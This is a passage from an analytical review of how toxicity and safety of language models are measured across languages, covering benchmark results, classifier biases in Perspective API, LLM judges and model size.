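| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 10% | 18% | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| SeaLLM | 9% | 60% | 43% | 39% | 36% |
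| Mistral 7B | 12% | 57% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 36% | 5% | 9% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 54% | 75% | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 32% | 15% | 16% | 45% |

English had the lowest rate for every model, but the rates in the other four columns don't support the strong correlation Hu and colleagues see between low-resource languages and toxicity. Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages in the world, yet three of the six models wrote hateful posts more often in Chinese than in Malay, and Llama's highest rate was in Chinese. Hu and colleagues concede that the Llama result shows that plentiful resources aren't enough to keep toxicity low. Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, but Qwen's rate rose from 0.1% in English to 36% in Singlish. The pattern looks more like a gap between standard English and everything else than a gradual rise as resources shrink.

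The results differed again in a third task, where models had to complete a hateful statement by choosing one of fifteen social groups or a neutral answer. GPT-4o mini picked a group 3% of the time in English and 73% in Tamil, even though only 0.4% of its Tamil replies in conversation were hateful. Mistral picked a group at least 93% of the time in every language except English, and nearly always a racial one. It may have favoured the same few options regardless of the statement.

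The exact rates are uncertain for two reasons. The statements aren't the same in every language, as the different totals show, so some of the gap may come from their content. GPT-4o mini also labeled which replies and posts, including its own, were hateful. Its labels mostly matched people's in a subset checked by hand, but a model that misses hate in Tamil when writing may also miss it when labeling.

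### When a model is too weak to be toxic

A model that is poor at a language can get a low toxicity score because it writes very little, or nothing that makes sense. Among the multilingual models in PolygloToxicityPrompts, Bloomz-560m had the lowest average toxicity and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest. But Bloomz-560m's continuations averaged only 96 characters, compared with 209 for Aya101 and 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jain and colleagues suspect that the Bloomz models scored low because their output was short and poor.

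This mainly affects comparisons between models, but it can also distort comparisons between languages. If a model writes worse text in Indonesian than in French, its Indonesian toxicity score will be too low and the real gap will be larger than it appears. The problem should be worst in languages that toxicity benchmarks don't yet cover.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They gave six models, including Aya101, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, covering abusive language, stereotypes, political manipulation and dangerous instructions. Two native speakers of each language marked whether each response was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the request.

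The models refused up to 69% of the requests in English but as few as 0% in Yoruba. This drop overstates the loss of safety, because most models understood little of the Yoruba and many of their responses were neither refusals nor harmful. Even Aya101, which its developers had trained on African languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

Suppose a model understands 28 of 100 requests and answers 14 of those harmfully. Its harmful-response rate is 14% across all requests, but 50% among the requests it understood. If a later version understands all 100 requests and still answers half of them harmfully, the overall rate will rise to 50%.

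Some of the models were capable enough to produce harmful responses. GPT-4o mini's harmful-response rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English, the widest gap in the study, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent across the three languages. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than all six. Better understanding would prevent falsely low scores caused by poor comprehension, but it wouldn't by itself make the models safer.

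### Too little text, or too little safety data?

Jain and colleagues propose that toxicity is high in Hindi both because models were trained on little Hindi text and because they have had no safety training in the language. Safety training on English examples may have a weaker effect when the prompt is in another language.

The effect of having less training text in a language is harder to predict. A model trained on little Hindi may not recognise that a passage is abusive, or may continue in the same style because it has learned few alternatives. But it has also been trained on less Hindi abuse that it could imitate.

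Languages with little training text usually have little safety data as well, so comparing high- and low-resource languages can't show which shortage explains the gap in toxicity. Comparing models before and after tuning can better separate the two. If scarce text were the main cause, the gap should already exist in base models, whereas a lack of safety data should create or widen it during tuning.

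The detailed results in PolygloToxicityPrompts allow a rough version of this comparison for Italian, which is at the medium level. Tuning made both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B less toxic, but it lowered toxicity less in Italian than in English, French, German and Spanish together. The base version of Llama 2 was slightly less toxic in Italian (0.256) than in the other four languages (0.271), while the chat version was slightly more toxic in Italian (0.101 against 0.093). Mistral showed the same pattern, scoring 0.237 in Italian and 0.273 in the other four before tuning, and 0.197 and 0.184 after it.

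That suggests, though not firmly, that safety data is the cause. The reversal may only reflect how the classifier scores harmless text in each language. Toxicity probability depends less on such small differences, and it also reversed for Llama 2 7B, from 44.9% in Italian against 48.1% before tuning to 1.2% against 0.7% after. But for Mistral, the two figures only became equal, at 34.4%. Italian also has plenty of training text, so the comparison can't show what happens in a language with very little.

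The two Southeast Asian models in SGToxicGuard also suggest that being better at a language doesn't make a model safer in it. SeaLLM's developers had tuned it for the region's languages, but it gave hateful replies in Singlish, Chinese and Tamil more often than any of the general models. SEA-LION's developers had the same aim, but its rate of hateful replies was about 1% or less in every language. The two models differ in too many ways to show why their rates were so different. A cleaner experiment would start from one base model and vary the amounts of Tamil text and Tamil safety data separately.

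## Can toxicity scores be compared across languages?

In PolygloToxicityPrompts, average toxicity was 0.02 to 0.05 higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A classifier that is slightly stricter in one language than in another could produce a gap of that size or hide a larger one. Perspective API makes errors at least that big in German, and it has missed insults that Indian readers recognise at once. Its scores are still good enough to compare two models in the same language, as long as researchers scored both at about the same time. They are much weaker evidence that a model is more toxic in one language than in another.

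### German text scores too high

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored the toxicity of 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. German speakers might be ruder on Twitter, so the researchers also machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and compared the scores of the two versions. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for their English translations.

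In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the median German tweet scored 0.085 higher for toxicity than its English translation, while the median difference for Italian was close to zero. A translation program can make a text milder, but if that explained the German result, the Italian tweets should have lost toxicity in translation too. Translating Italian tweets into both German and English gave similar results. German scores were also higher for the summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia pages, which contain hardly any abuse in either language.

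The German scores look like the product of a technical fault. More than 10% of them fell on a handful of exact values, identical to eight decimal places, whereas scores in the other countries formed a smooth curve. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the spikes at those values. One possible cause, mentioned by Jain and colleagues, is that Perspective API uses separate single-language networks for German and Portuguese and one shared model for the other languages. Nogara and colleagues didn't test Portuguese, but they cite a study by Hoseini and colleagues in which German and Portuguese Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory scored higher than English ones. That result fits this explanation, though the German and Portuguese messages may really have been more toxic.

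An extra 0.085 makes little difference for a harmless tweet, but a platform that removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would remove about ten times as many in German as in English translation. Nogara and colleagues conclude that the bias grows with toxicity, because a tweet's German score had a correlation of 0.9 with how far it exceeded the English score. Part of that correlation is automatic, since the German score is also used to calculate the difference. If every English translation scored near zero, the correlation would be close to 1 however the classifier scored the German tweets.

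### Insults the classifier doesn't know

Other errors go in the opposite direction, with toxic text scoring too low. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective API scored an English sentence beginning with a strong obscenity at 0.97, but at only 0.10 when the Hindi equivalent replaced the obscenity. A sentence with "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, scored 0.18, but 0.71 with the slur spelled out as "prostitutes in the press". Some harmless sentences also scored high. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!"

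To find such errors systematically, they collected 73 million tweets from seven countries where many people write in English, including India, Nigeria and the Philippines. For each country they picked out words that were unusually common in tweets with high toxicity scores. They put each word into 33 template sentences, such as one about going to the movies with someone, and grouped the words by how much each one changed the scores. Then 25 people per country rated how offensive the words were.

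Words like "muslim" and "feminist" raised the toxicity scores of sentences, but Indian raters found them no more offensive than words that barely changed the scores. The raters did find a third group of words offensive, including slurs like "presstitute" that the classifier only partly recognised. Nigerian raters, however, judged the group that included "feminist" slightly more offensive than the partly recognised words, so an outsider can't always tell which scores are mistakes.

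Hartmann and colleagues cite the score of 0.10 as an example of bias across languages, but it applies only to an English sentence that begins with a Hindi word in Latin letters. This is a common way to write online in India, but it isn't Hindi text. The scores also date from 2021 or earlier, before Lees and colleagues described the newer multilingual classifier.

### Which way the errors push

In PolygloToxicityPrompts, an error in the classifier has two effects, because Perspective API both sorted the prompts and scored the continuations. A simple model shows how they combine. Suppose the classifier adds an error b to every score in one language. A prompt with a score of s then has a true toxicity of only s − b. If a model's continuation reproduces a fraction a of the prompt's toxicity, its recorded score is

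a(s − b) + b = as + (1 − a)b.

So a fraction *a* of the error cancels out. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the toxicity of prompts and continuations. Since the prompts' scores are more spread out than the continuations', this implies that *a* is about 0.35, so roughly 65% of the error remains.

For German, an error of 0.085 would leave about 0.055. Since German is one of seven languages at the high resource level, that 0.055 would raise the level's average by about 0.008. Correcting for this would widen GPT-3.5's gap between the low and high levels from 0.019 to about 0.027, so the German bias may have hidden part of the effect Jain and colleagues reported. The correction is rough because 0.085 is a median for mostly harmless tweets, and the benchmark's prompts are much more toxic.

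Unrecognised insults have the opposite effect and lower the scores. If the classifier misses many Hindi insults, models are even more toxic in Hindi than their scores indicate, and those scores were already among the highest. But if it also treats the names of religions and ethnic groups as insults in Hindi, as it did in Indian English, the Hindi scores could be too high. Without Hindi text that people have rated, we don't know whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

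Indonesian matters most because it seems to be the only language at the low resource level. Neither Nogara and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues tested it. By the same calculation, an error of 0.03 in Indonesian would produce GPT-3.5's entire gap. An error as large as the German one would produce even the largest gap of any model, 0.051 for Bloomz-1b7. The benchmark's main result about resource levels therefore depends on the size of the scoring error in Indonesian, which nobody seems to have measured.

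Comparisons within one language are safer. If the classifier always inflates German scores by about the same amount, most of the error cancels out when researchers compare German scores before and after tuning. But if the error grows with toxicity, as Nogara and colleagues believe, it doesn't cancel out, and tuning would look more effective in German than it is. This possibility weakens the earlier comparison, in which tuning seemed to work less well in Italian than in a group of four languages that included German.

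The same score can also mean different things in different settings. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a set of texts in which half were toxic. On such a set, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that there are nine toxic texts for every harmless one. The odds change with the share of toxic text:

odds that the text is toxic = (0.9 / 0.1) × (share toxic / share harmless).

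If 20% of a model's continuations are toxic, one that scores 0.9 has about a 69% chance of being toxic. If only 1% are, the chance is about 8%. Gehman and colleagues' reading of the score as a probability therefore holds only where toxic and harmless texts are about equally common. For a model that rarely produces toxic text, many of the continuations counted as toxic may be false alarms, and differences between languages may mostly reflect how many false alarms the classifier produces in each.

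### A scale that changes over time

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without announcing every update. Retraining is reasonable, since slurs change and old versions had known biases, but it puts scores from different years on different scales.

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% drop, though their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The dataset's designers had put 25,000 full sentences in the highest of four toxicity bands, and about 5,200 remained there after rescoring.

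The changes also affected model rankings. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, ranked 37 language models by the share of their continuations that Perspective API scored as toxic. Its maintainers scored each model when they added it, so models added at different times had scores from different versions of the classifier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, the results of 13 models changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, although its continuations were the same.

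The shift in scores also varied by method. Rescoring UDDIA, a new method of making models less toxic, within months of the original result lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. Yet UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods in the same test after rescoring, while an older method looked better. Researchers therefore can't correct old scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

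All these texts were in English, so the results don't show whether scores in other languages moved by the same amount. If Jigsaw reduced false alarms in English but not in Indonesian, models would look safer in English relative to Indonesian without having changed. Researchers can now check this by comparing, language by language, the scores Jain and colleagues published in 2024 with those Hartmann and colleagues got when they rescored the benchmark's texts in 2026.

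### Long texts and the 501-character limit

According to their appendix, Jain and colleagues scored each text whole instead of splitting long texts and scoring the parts. The classifier would therefore have missed any abuse beyond its apparent limit of 501 characters. Neither they nor Hartmann and colleagues tested how the limit affected PolygloToxicityPrompts, so what follows is an inference from the lengths of the texts.

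The limit probably had little effect on the scores of Bloomz-560m and Aya101, whose continuations were on average much shorter. GPT-3.5 Turbo's continuations were on average slightly longer than the limit, and the longest allowed would be about 2,000 characters in English. The classifier therefore missed the later parts of many GPT-3.5 continuations, including any abuse that began there. GPT-3.5 already had the highest average toxicity of the multilingual models, and its true average may be higher.

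The 501-character limit also affects comparisons between languages. In English, 501 characters are about 85 words. In Chinese, where most words take one or two characters, they hold roughly three times as much text, so the classifier has more chances to detect an insult in a long Chinese continuation than in an equally long English one. The limit can't explain why Aya101 and the smallest Bloomz model were so toxic in Hindi and Czech, because most of their continuations were short enough for the classifier to process in full.

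The limit may also have weakened the measured link between prompts and continuations. A model continues from the end of a prompt, but the classifier scored only the beginning of long prompts. If the tone changed halfway through, the score didn't describe the part the model was most likely to imitate. Models may therefore copy the tone of a prompt more closely than the correlation of 0.49 suggests.

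### One tool for filtering and grading

Researchers and companies have used Perspective API to filter training data and to evaluate language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 29 that used it for filtering and 61 that used it for evaluation. Google and DeepMind are among the developers that have reported filtering training text with it.

Using the same classifier to filter training data and to score the model's output hides the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it doesn't recognise a Hindi slur. The filter leaves pages with that slur in the training data, the model learns to use it, and the classifier then gives the model's output a low toxicity score. A Hindi speaker, or a classifier that recognises the slur, would find the problem.

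When training data is filtered with Perspective API, false alarms also remove a lot of harmless text written in African-American English or by gay and transgender people, so the model learns less about how these groups speak. This loss doesn't show up in the final toxicity test, because a model scores better by avoiding the same text. A strict filter could remove many harmless German pages, although none of these studies measured that.

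Jigsaw also funded part of the research behind PolygloToxicityPrompts. Jain and colleagues disclose this, mention the German bias and encourage others to score the benchmark with different classifiers. If a classifier with different training data also gave Hindi and Czech the highest toxicity scores, errors peculiar to Perspective API would be unlikely to explain the result.

### What remains after the shutdown

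Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to a replacement. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including PolygloToxicityPrompts. The archive contains record numbers, scores and details of each query but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some of those datasets consist of social media posts that have since disappeared.

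The archive could help connect old results to new ones. Researchers can run a new classifier on the archived texts and work out, separately for each language, how its scores relate to the old ones. They could then estimate the score Perspective API would have given a new model's output. These estimates would be least reliable for text unlike anything in the archive, and they would reproduce the old errors, including the German one. They would be useful for tracking trends over the years but wouldn't show in which language a model's output is really more toxic.

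None of the replacements solves the problem. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, covers only seven languages to Perspective API's 18, and its developers trained it on data that Jigsaw released. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Guard models such as Llama Guard let users define harm in the prompt, which is more flexible, but studies that use different prompts measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear, tested account of what it measures.

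### Can language models judge toxicity instead?

Many researchers now ask a language model to rate the toxicity of text. A model can read a long passage, follow written guidelines and work in dozens of languages. RTP-LX is a good test of this approach because three native speakers per language labelled its texts.

In May 2024, de Wynter and colleagues gave ten models the same guidelines and rating scales as the human raters, with examples. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, four versions of Llama, two each of Gemma and Mistral, and Llama Guard.

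How good the models looked depended on the measure. Simple agreement is the share of texts to which a model and the people gave the same label. This can be misleading when one label is very common. If 80 of 100 texts are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmful agrees with people 80% of the time without having read anything. Weighted kappa corrects for this:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

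A disagreement counts more when the labels are further apart, so confusing 1 with 3 counts more than confusing 1 with 2. For the judge that calls everything harmful, the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance are both 20%, so its kappa is zero.

Llama Guard had the highest simple agreement of the ten models but the second-lowest kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, averaging 0.40, compared with 0.62 between people. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.34, and Gemma 2B was lowest at 0.08, only slightly better than chance.

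The models were fairly good at recognising violence, sexual content and insults, but bad at recognising identity attacks, bias and especially microaggressions. Microaggressions are remarks that stereotype a group without open hostility, such as asking someone "where are you really from?". People agreed with one another about equally well on all of these categories, so the subtle ones weren't just too vague to label. On the three-point scale for specific harms, the models tended to mark a harm as absent or extreme and rarely chose the middle label, which the guidelines assigned to cases that depend on context.

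Many models also marked harmless text as harmful. The translators had written a benign ending for each prompt, and the share that models marked as harmful ranged from almost zero for Llama Guard to 40% for Gemma 2B. A model can therefore miss a veiled insult and flag a polite sentence in the same language. All ten models also agreed with people less in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, by up to about 10%.

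The ten models are old, and current ones would almost certainly do better, but they still need to be checked in each language. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by several leading AI developers, describes a later Singapore-led test by government institutes. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and compared model judges with human experts. The two differed considerably in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is among the best-resourced languages, so a language's resource level doesn't show whether a judge is reliable in it.

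Guard models can fail even more sharply. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites results from RabakBench, a test for Singapore. The test uses F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A guard model called WildGuard scored 79% in Singlish and 2% in Tamil. A commercial filter from Amazon scored 67% in Singlish and 0.06% in Chinese. WildGuard's failure in Tamil is unsurprising because its developers had evaluated it only in English, but an average across languages would not show it.

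The effect of such errors on a measured gap is easy to calculate. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is r, and the judge detects a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

m = r·d + (1 − r)·f.

Suppose that 5% of a model's responses are harmful in each of two languages. In the first, the judge finds 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 5.5%. In the second, it finds 60% and wrongly flags 5%, so the measured rate is 7.8%. The model looks more harmful in the second language, although its true rate is the same in both and the judge misses more of the harmful responses there.

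False alarms matter most when harmful responses are rare. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani found that 11% of responses in Slovenian were harmful, compared with less than 4% in English and other western European languages. If the true Slovenian rate were 3%, a false-alarm rate of about 8% would be enough to produce the 11% figure. False alarms aren't the most likely explanation, because the researchers used more than one model as a judge, and the judges would have had to make the same mistakes. But only Slovenian speakers who check a sample of the harmless responses can rule out this explanation.

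Once people have labelled such a sample, researchers can estimate d and f for each language and solve for the true rate:

r = (m − f) / (d − f).

If the false-alarm rate f is about 5%, 1,000 harmless responses are enough to estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points. That precision is enough to confirm a seven-point gap but not a two-point gap.

### What better tests need

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and ten test general abilities. Native speakers produced all the data in only eight of the 37, and most of the others combined native, translated and synthetic text. When building their safety benchmark, LinguaSafe's developers found errors in 71% of their machine translations into Bengali, which they reduced to 12% with a process that included rewriting by a language model and human correction. Even correct translations tend to be formal.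 In an Indonesian test that Mustafa and Wu describe, models that seemed safe with formal prompts gave unsafe answers much more often when the prompts were in colloquial Indonesian or in local languages such as Javanese.

Existing benchmarks are weakest on dialects and mixed languages. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 cover only the standard written form of each language, although hundreds of millions of people mix languages or write in dialect every day. Most of these benchmarks would not cover Ghosh and colleagues' example of a Hindi insult in an English sentence.

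Prompts written by native speakers still have limitations. The 12,000 prompts collected for one Arabic benchmark came from 110 people in eight countries, but about two-thirds of those people were from Egypt. Prompts that speakers write separately in each language also differ in topic, so a test needs some matched prompts to separate the effect of the language from that of the prompt.

Human raters can't label everything a benchmark produces. In PolygloToxicityPrompts, each model generates 50,000 continuations per language. At one minute per rating, having three people rate each continuation would take 2,500 hours. At the $10 to $46.50 an hour that de Wynter and colleagues paid their raters, that would cost between $25,000 and $116,000 for one model in one language. Three ratings for each of 1,000 continuations would cost about $500 to $2,300. The realistic plan is to score everything automatically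 and have people label a sample in each language to measure the classifier's errors.

Money is one obstacle, but reading abuse for weeks can also harm raters' mental health, as Pozzobon and colleagues point out, and in some languages few people are trained for the work. It took more than 20 institutions to gather the roughly 75,000 texts in AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages.

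People also disagree about what is toxic. Majority votes hide this, so Hartmann and colleagues want a toxicity score to reflect the share of people who would find a text toxic. A text that half of the raters object to would get a middling score, even if a classifier is certain that it contains a swear word. Readers comparing two languages could also see whether they differ in how toxic the texts are or in how much their speakers disagree.

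Human labels aren't necessarily comparable between languages either, because three Thai raters may be stricter than three Danish ones. De Wynter and colleagues gave all their raters the same statement of values to use when in doubt, which helps but also makes the labels less faithful to local norms. Having bilingual people rate texts in both of their languages would also partly help, by showing whether the two groups of raters use the scale in the same way.

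A classifier with a permanent version number, which anyone can download and run, would prevent the unannounced changes that affected HELM. For services that do change, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added to a benchmark. If the control scores have changed, all the older models need rescoring too.

The prompts can't stay fixed forever, however. Public test prompts end up in training data, and a model may then do well because it has seen them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing prompts regularly. But new prompts make old results harder to compare. Running the old and new prompts on the same few models would show how much of a change in scores comes from the prompts.

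The Forum's brief is about weapons and hacking, but its advice on grading applies equally to toxicity. The Forum recommends testing a model judge separately in each language and cultural setting before relying on it, and reporting results by language, dialect and type of harm instead of as one average. It also recommends publishing how much the raters disagreed.

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers on multilingual safety from 2021 to 2025. The datasets covered 111 languages, but Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while some languages, such as Burmese, appeared in only one. The table shows how many datasets included at least one language from each of Joshi and colleagues' six classes.

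| Resource class | Share of datasets with at least one such language |
|---|---|
| 5 (most resources) | 89.7% |
| 4 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 48.7% |
| 2 | 28.2% |
| 1 | 20.5% |
| 0 (fewest resources) | 7.7% |

These figures overstate coverage of the lower classes, because a dataset counts even if it includes only one language from a class that contains hundreds. Mustafa and Wu cite an earlier review by Yong and colleagues (2025) of nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences as evidence that English dominates safety research. In Mustafa and Wu's own review, only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten benchmarks for general abilities. Researchers have therefore already built the networks needed to collect good data in many of these languages, but have mostly used them for purposes other than safety.

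Mustafa and Wu's scores for individual benchmarks are less certain than their counts. One author graded every benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine qualities, and the other independently regraded twelve of them. The two gave the same grade 51% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.43. Their agreement was among the lowest on whether the data were native and on how well a benchmark covered dialects. Their review also leaves out PolygloToxicityPrompts.

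Governments and companies have begun to acknowledge the shortage. According to the Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for tests in neglected languages and cultural settings. Five months later, the Forum found that most multilingual safety benchmarks still covered only 10 to 20 languages. It proposes full testing in a group of priority languages, basic testing in a second group and a minimum standard for the rest. It also proposes covering more languages in tests of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose any language.

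Adding languages will help only if the labels are good, but even small languages can have good labels. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared test of hate-speech detection in English and three Indian languages. The best system scored higher in Bodo, the least-resourced of the four, than in English (F1 of 0.85 versus 0.81). Raters also agreed far more about the Bodo texts than the English ones (kappa of 0.63 versus 0.37).

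## Are larger models more toxic?

Larger base models tend to write more toxic text than smaller ones from the same family, but most of the increase occurs at small sizes. Among models with safety training, size has no consistent effect. PolygloToxicityPrompts states in its abstract that toxicity rises with model size, which readers could take as a claim about chatbots. In a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Jain and colleagues limit the claim to base models within the same family, up to a certain size.

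### Comparing all base models

When Jain and colleagues pooled their base models, the correlation between parameter count and the toxicity of the continuations was 0.015. It was statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning that if size and toxicity were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong less than once in 1,000 tries.

The correlation of 0.015 between model size and toxicity is negligible. Its square is about 0.0002, so size accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in toxicity scores. The scores of most base models have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so a model one standard deviation larger than average would score only about 0.004 higher.

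A correlation as small as 0.015 can be statistically significant because there were so many continuations. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, where n is the number of data points. The eight Pythia models alone generated 400,000 English continuations, which gives a standard error of about 0.0016, less than a ninth of the correlation.

But this calculation treats every continuation as independent, although each prompt had ten continuations and models tested in the same language got the same prompts. For a claim about models in general, the relevant sample size is the number of models, and the detailed results include fewer than twenty base models. With twenty models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be significant even at the usual 5% level.

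Differences between model families also obscure any effect of size. The 1B Pythia model (one billion parameters) averaged 0.312 for toxicity in English, while the 13B Llama 2 base model averaged 0.298 across English, French, German and Spanish. The two models were trained on different text and tested in different sets of languages.

### Comparing sizes within one family

The Pythia models share the same training data and other settings and differ only in size, so they allow a much cleaner comparison. The last column of the table gives the effect size relative to the smallest model.

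| Pythia model | Average toxicity in English | Toxicity probability | Cohen's d vs 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.210 | 37.5% | – |
| 160M | 0.249 | 43.0% | 0.19 |
| 410M | 0.295 | 46.7% | 0.37 |
| 1B | 0.312 | 48.7% | 0.44 |
| 1.4B | 0.318 | 48.5% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.323 | 48.6% | 0.47 |
| 6.9B | 0.328 | 49.7% | 0.49 |
| 12B | 0.328 | 49.3% | 0.49 |

Jain and colleagues report that every model with at least 1B parameters was more toxic than the 70M model, with an effect size (d) of at least 0.3. The differences between resource levels were smaller, at most 0.25. In their analysis, toxicity levels off near 2.8B parameters, but 86% of the total rise occurred by 1B. Making the model twelve times larger after that added less than one percentage point to the toxicity probability.

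In other model families, toxicity levels off at different sizes or does not level off in the range tested. The 13B Llama 2 base model was more toxic than the 7B model, by 0.027 in English, French, German and Spanish and by 0.030 in Italian. Both differences are small (d of about 0.13 and 0.16).

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) tested four sizes of the first Llama model on RealToxicityPrompts. Average toxicity was nearly flat at 0.106, 0.104 and 0.107 for the 7B, 13B and 33B models, then rose to 0.128 for the 65B model. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence politely and respectfully made the three smaller models less toxic but raised the 65B model's score to 0.141. They concluded that toxicity increases with size, although without the instruction only the largest model was noticeably more toxic than the others.

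### Why earlier studies disagreed

In two earlier studies, toxicity didn't seem to depend on model size. In one, Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt. The most toxic continuation scored 0.58 on average for GPT-1, 0.51 for GPT-2 and 0.52 for GPT-3, which is far larger than the other two. These models were also trained on different text, so the scores compare model families and don't isolate the effect of size.

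*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two DeepMind models, Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion. Each generated 25,000 texts without a prompt. The mean toxicity was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. Chinchilla is the better model despite being smaller, because it was trained on more data, so the researchers concluded that better models are not necessarily more toxic. Touvron and colleagues replied that size might affect toxicity only within a model family, which Jain and colleagues then tested with Pythia.

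The prompts probably explain more of the disagreement. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher models of different sizes, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on a tenth of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. After toxic prompts, larger models wrote more toxic text, until toxicity levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and didn't rise with size. When a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant came before the prompt, toxicity tended to fall slightly with size, except after the most toxic prompts.

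A larger base model therefore seems to match the text it is given more closely. Half of the documents behind PolygloToxicityPrompts are toxic, so closer matching raises average toxicity. With mostly polite prompts, the same models might show no rise. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a study of models up to 14B, partly supports this explanation. Instructions in the prompt worked better in larger models, but steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it writes, worked less well in them, including when the aim was to reduce toxicity. The 65B Llama model is an exception because it became more toxic when told to be polite.

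### Is toxicity like memorisation?

Jain and colleagues suggest that toxicity is a "long-tail" phenomenon, made up of many patterns that are each rare in the training text. They think only models above about 1B parameters are large enough to learn these patterns, and they compare this to memorisation. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger language models memorise their training data faster.

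Grammar and common words matter far more for accurate prediction than rare slurs do, so a small model uses most of its capacity on common patterns. A larger model can also learn which insults tend to follow which kinds of text. Once it predicts insults about as often as they occur, predicting more would make it less accurate. Further growth therefore shouldn't make it more toxic, which would explain the plateau.

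This account is plausible, but the Pythia results don't test it. The smallest models may score low just because they write poor text, as Jain and colleagues suspect of Bloomz-560m. The better matching that Rae and colleagues observed could produce the same curve even if the models learned no rare insults.

Larger Pythia models may also produce more toxic text because they remember more of the pages the prompts were taken from. Some of the English prompts come from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Researchers could check this by comparing the models' continuations with the real second halves of the pages, which Jain and colleagues kept. If exact matches became more common with model size, and toxicity stopped rising once the researchers removed those pages, the Pythia curve would be weak evidence about other model families.

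### Models with safety training

Jain and colleagues also compared three sizes of two safety-trained families, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2-DPO. The table gives average toxicity over English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, calculated from their detailed results. They didn't report results for a 70B Llama 2 base model.

| Family | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.268 | 0.296 | – |
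| Llama 2 Chat | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.088 |
| Tulu 2-DPO | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.108 |

Llama 2 Chat was least toxic at 13B, the size at which Tulu 2-DPO was most toxic. From 7B to 70B, Llama 2 Chat became slightly less toxic overall and Tulu 2-DPO slightly more. The differences involving the 70B models all had a d below 0.15, and Jain and colleagues drew no conclusion about the effect of size. Tuning had a far larger effect than size, lowering the average toxicity of the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models by about ten times the difference between them. The 13B model was more toxic than the 7B one before tuning and less toxic after it.

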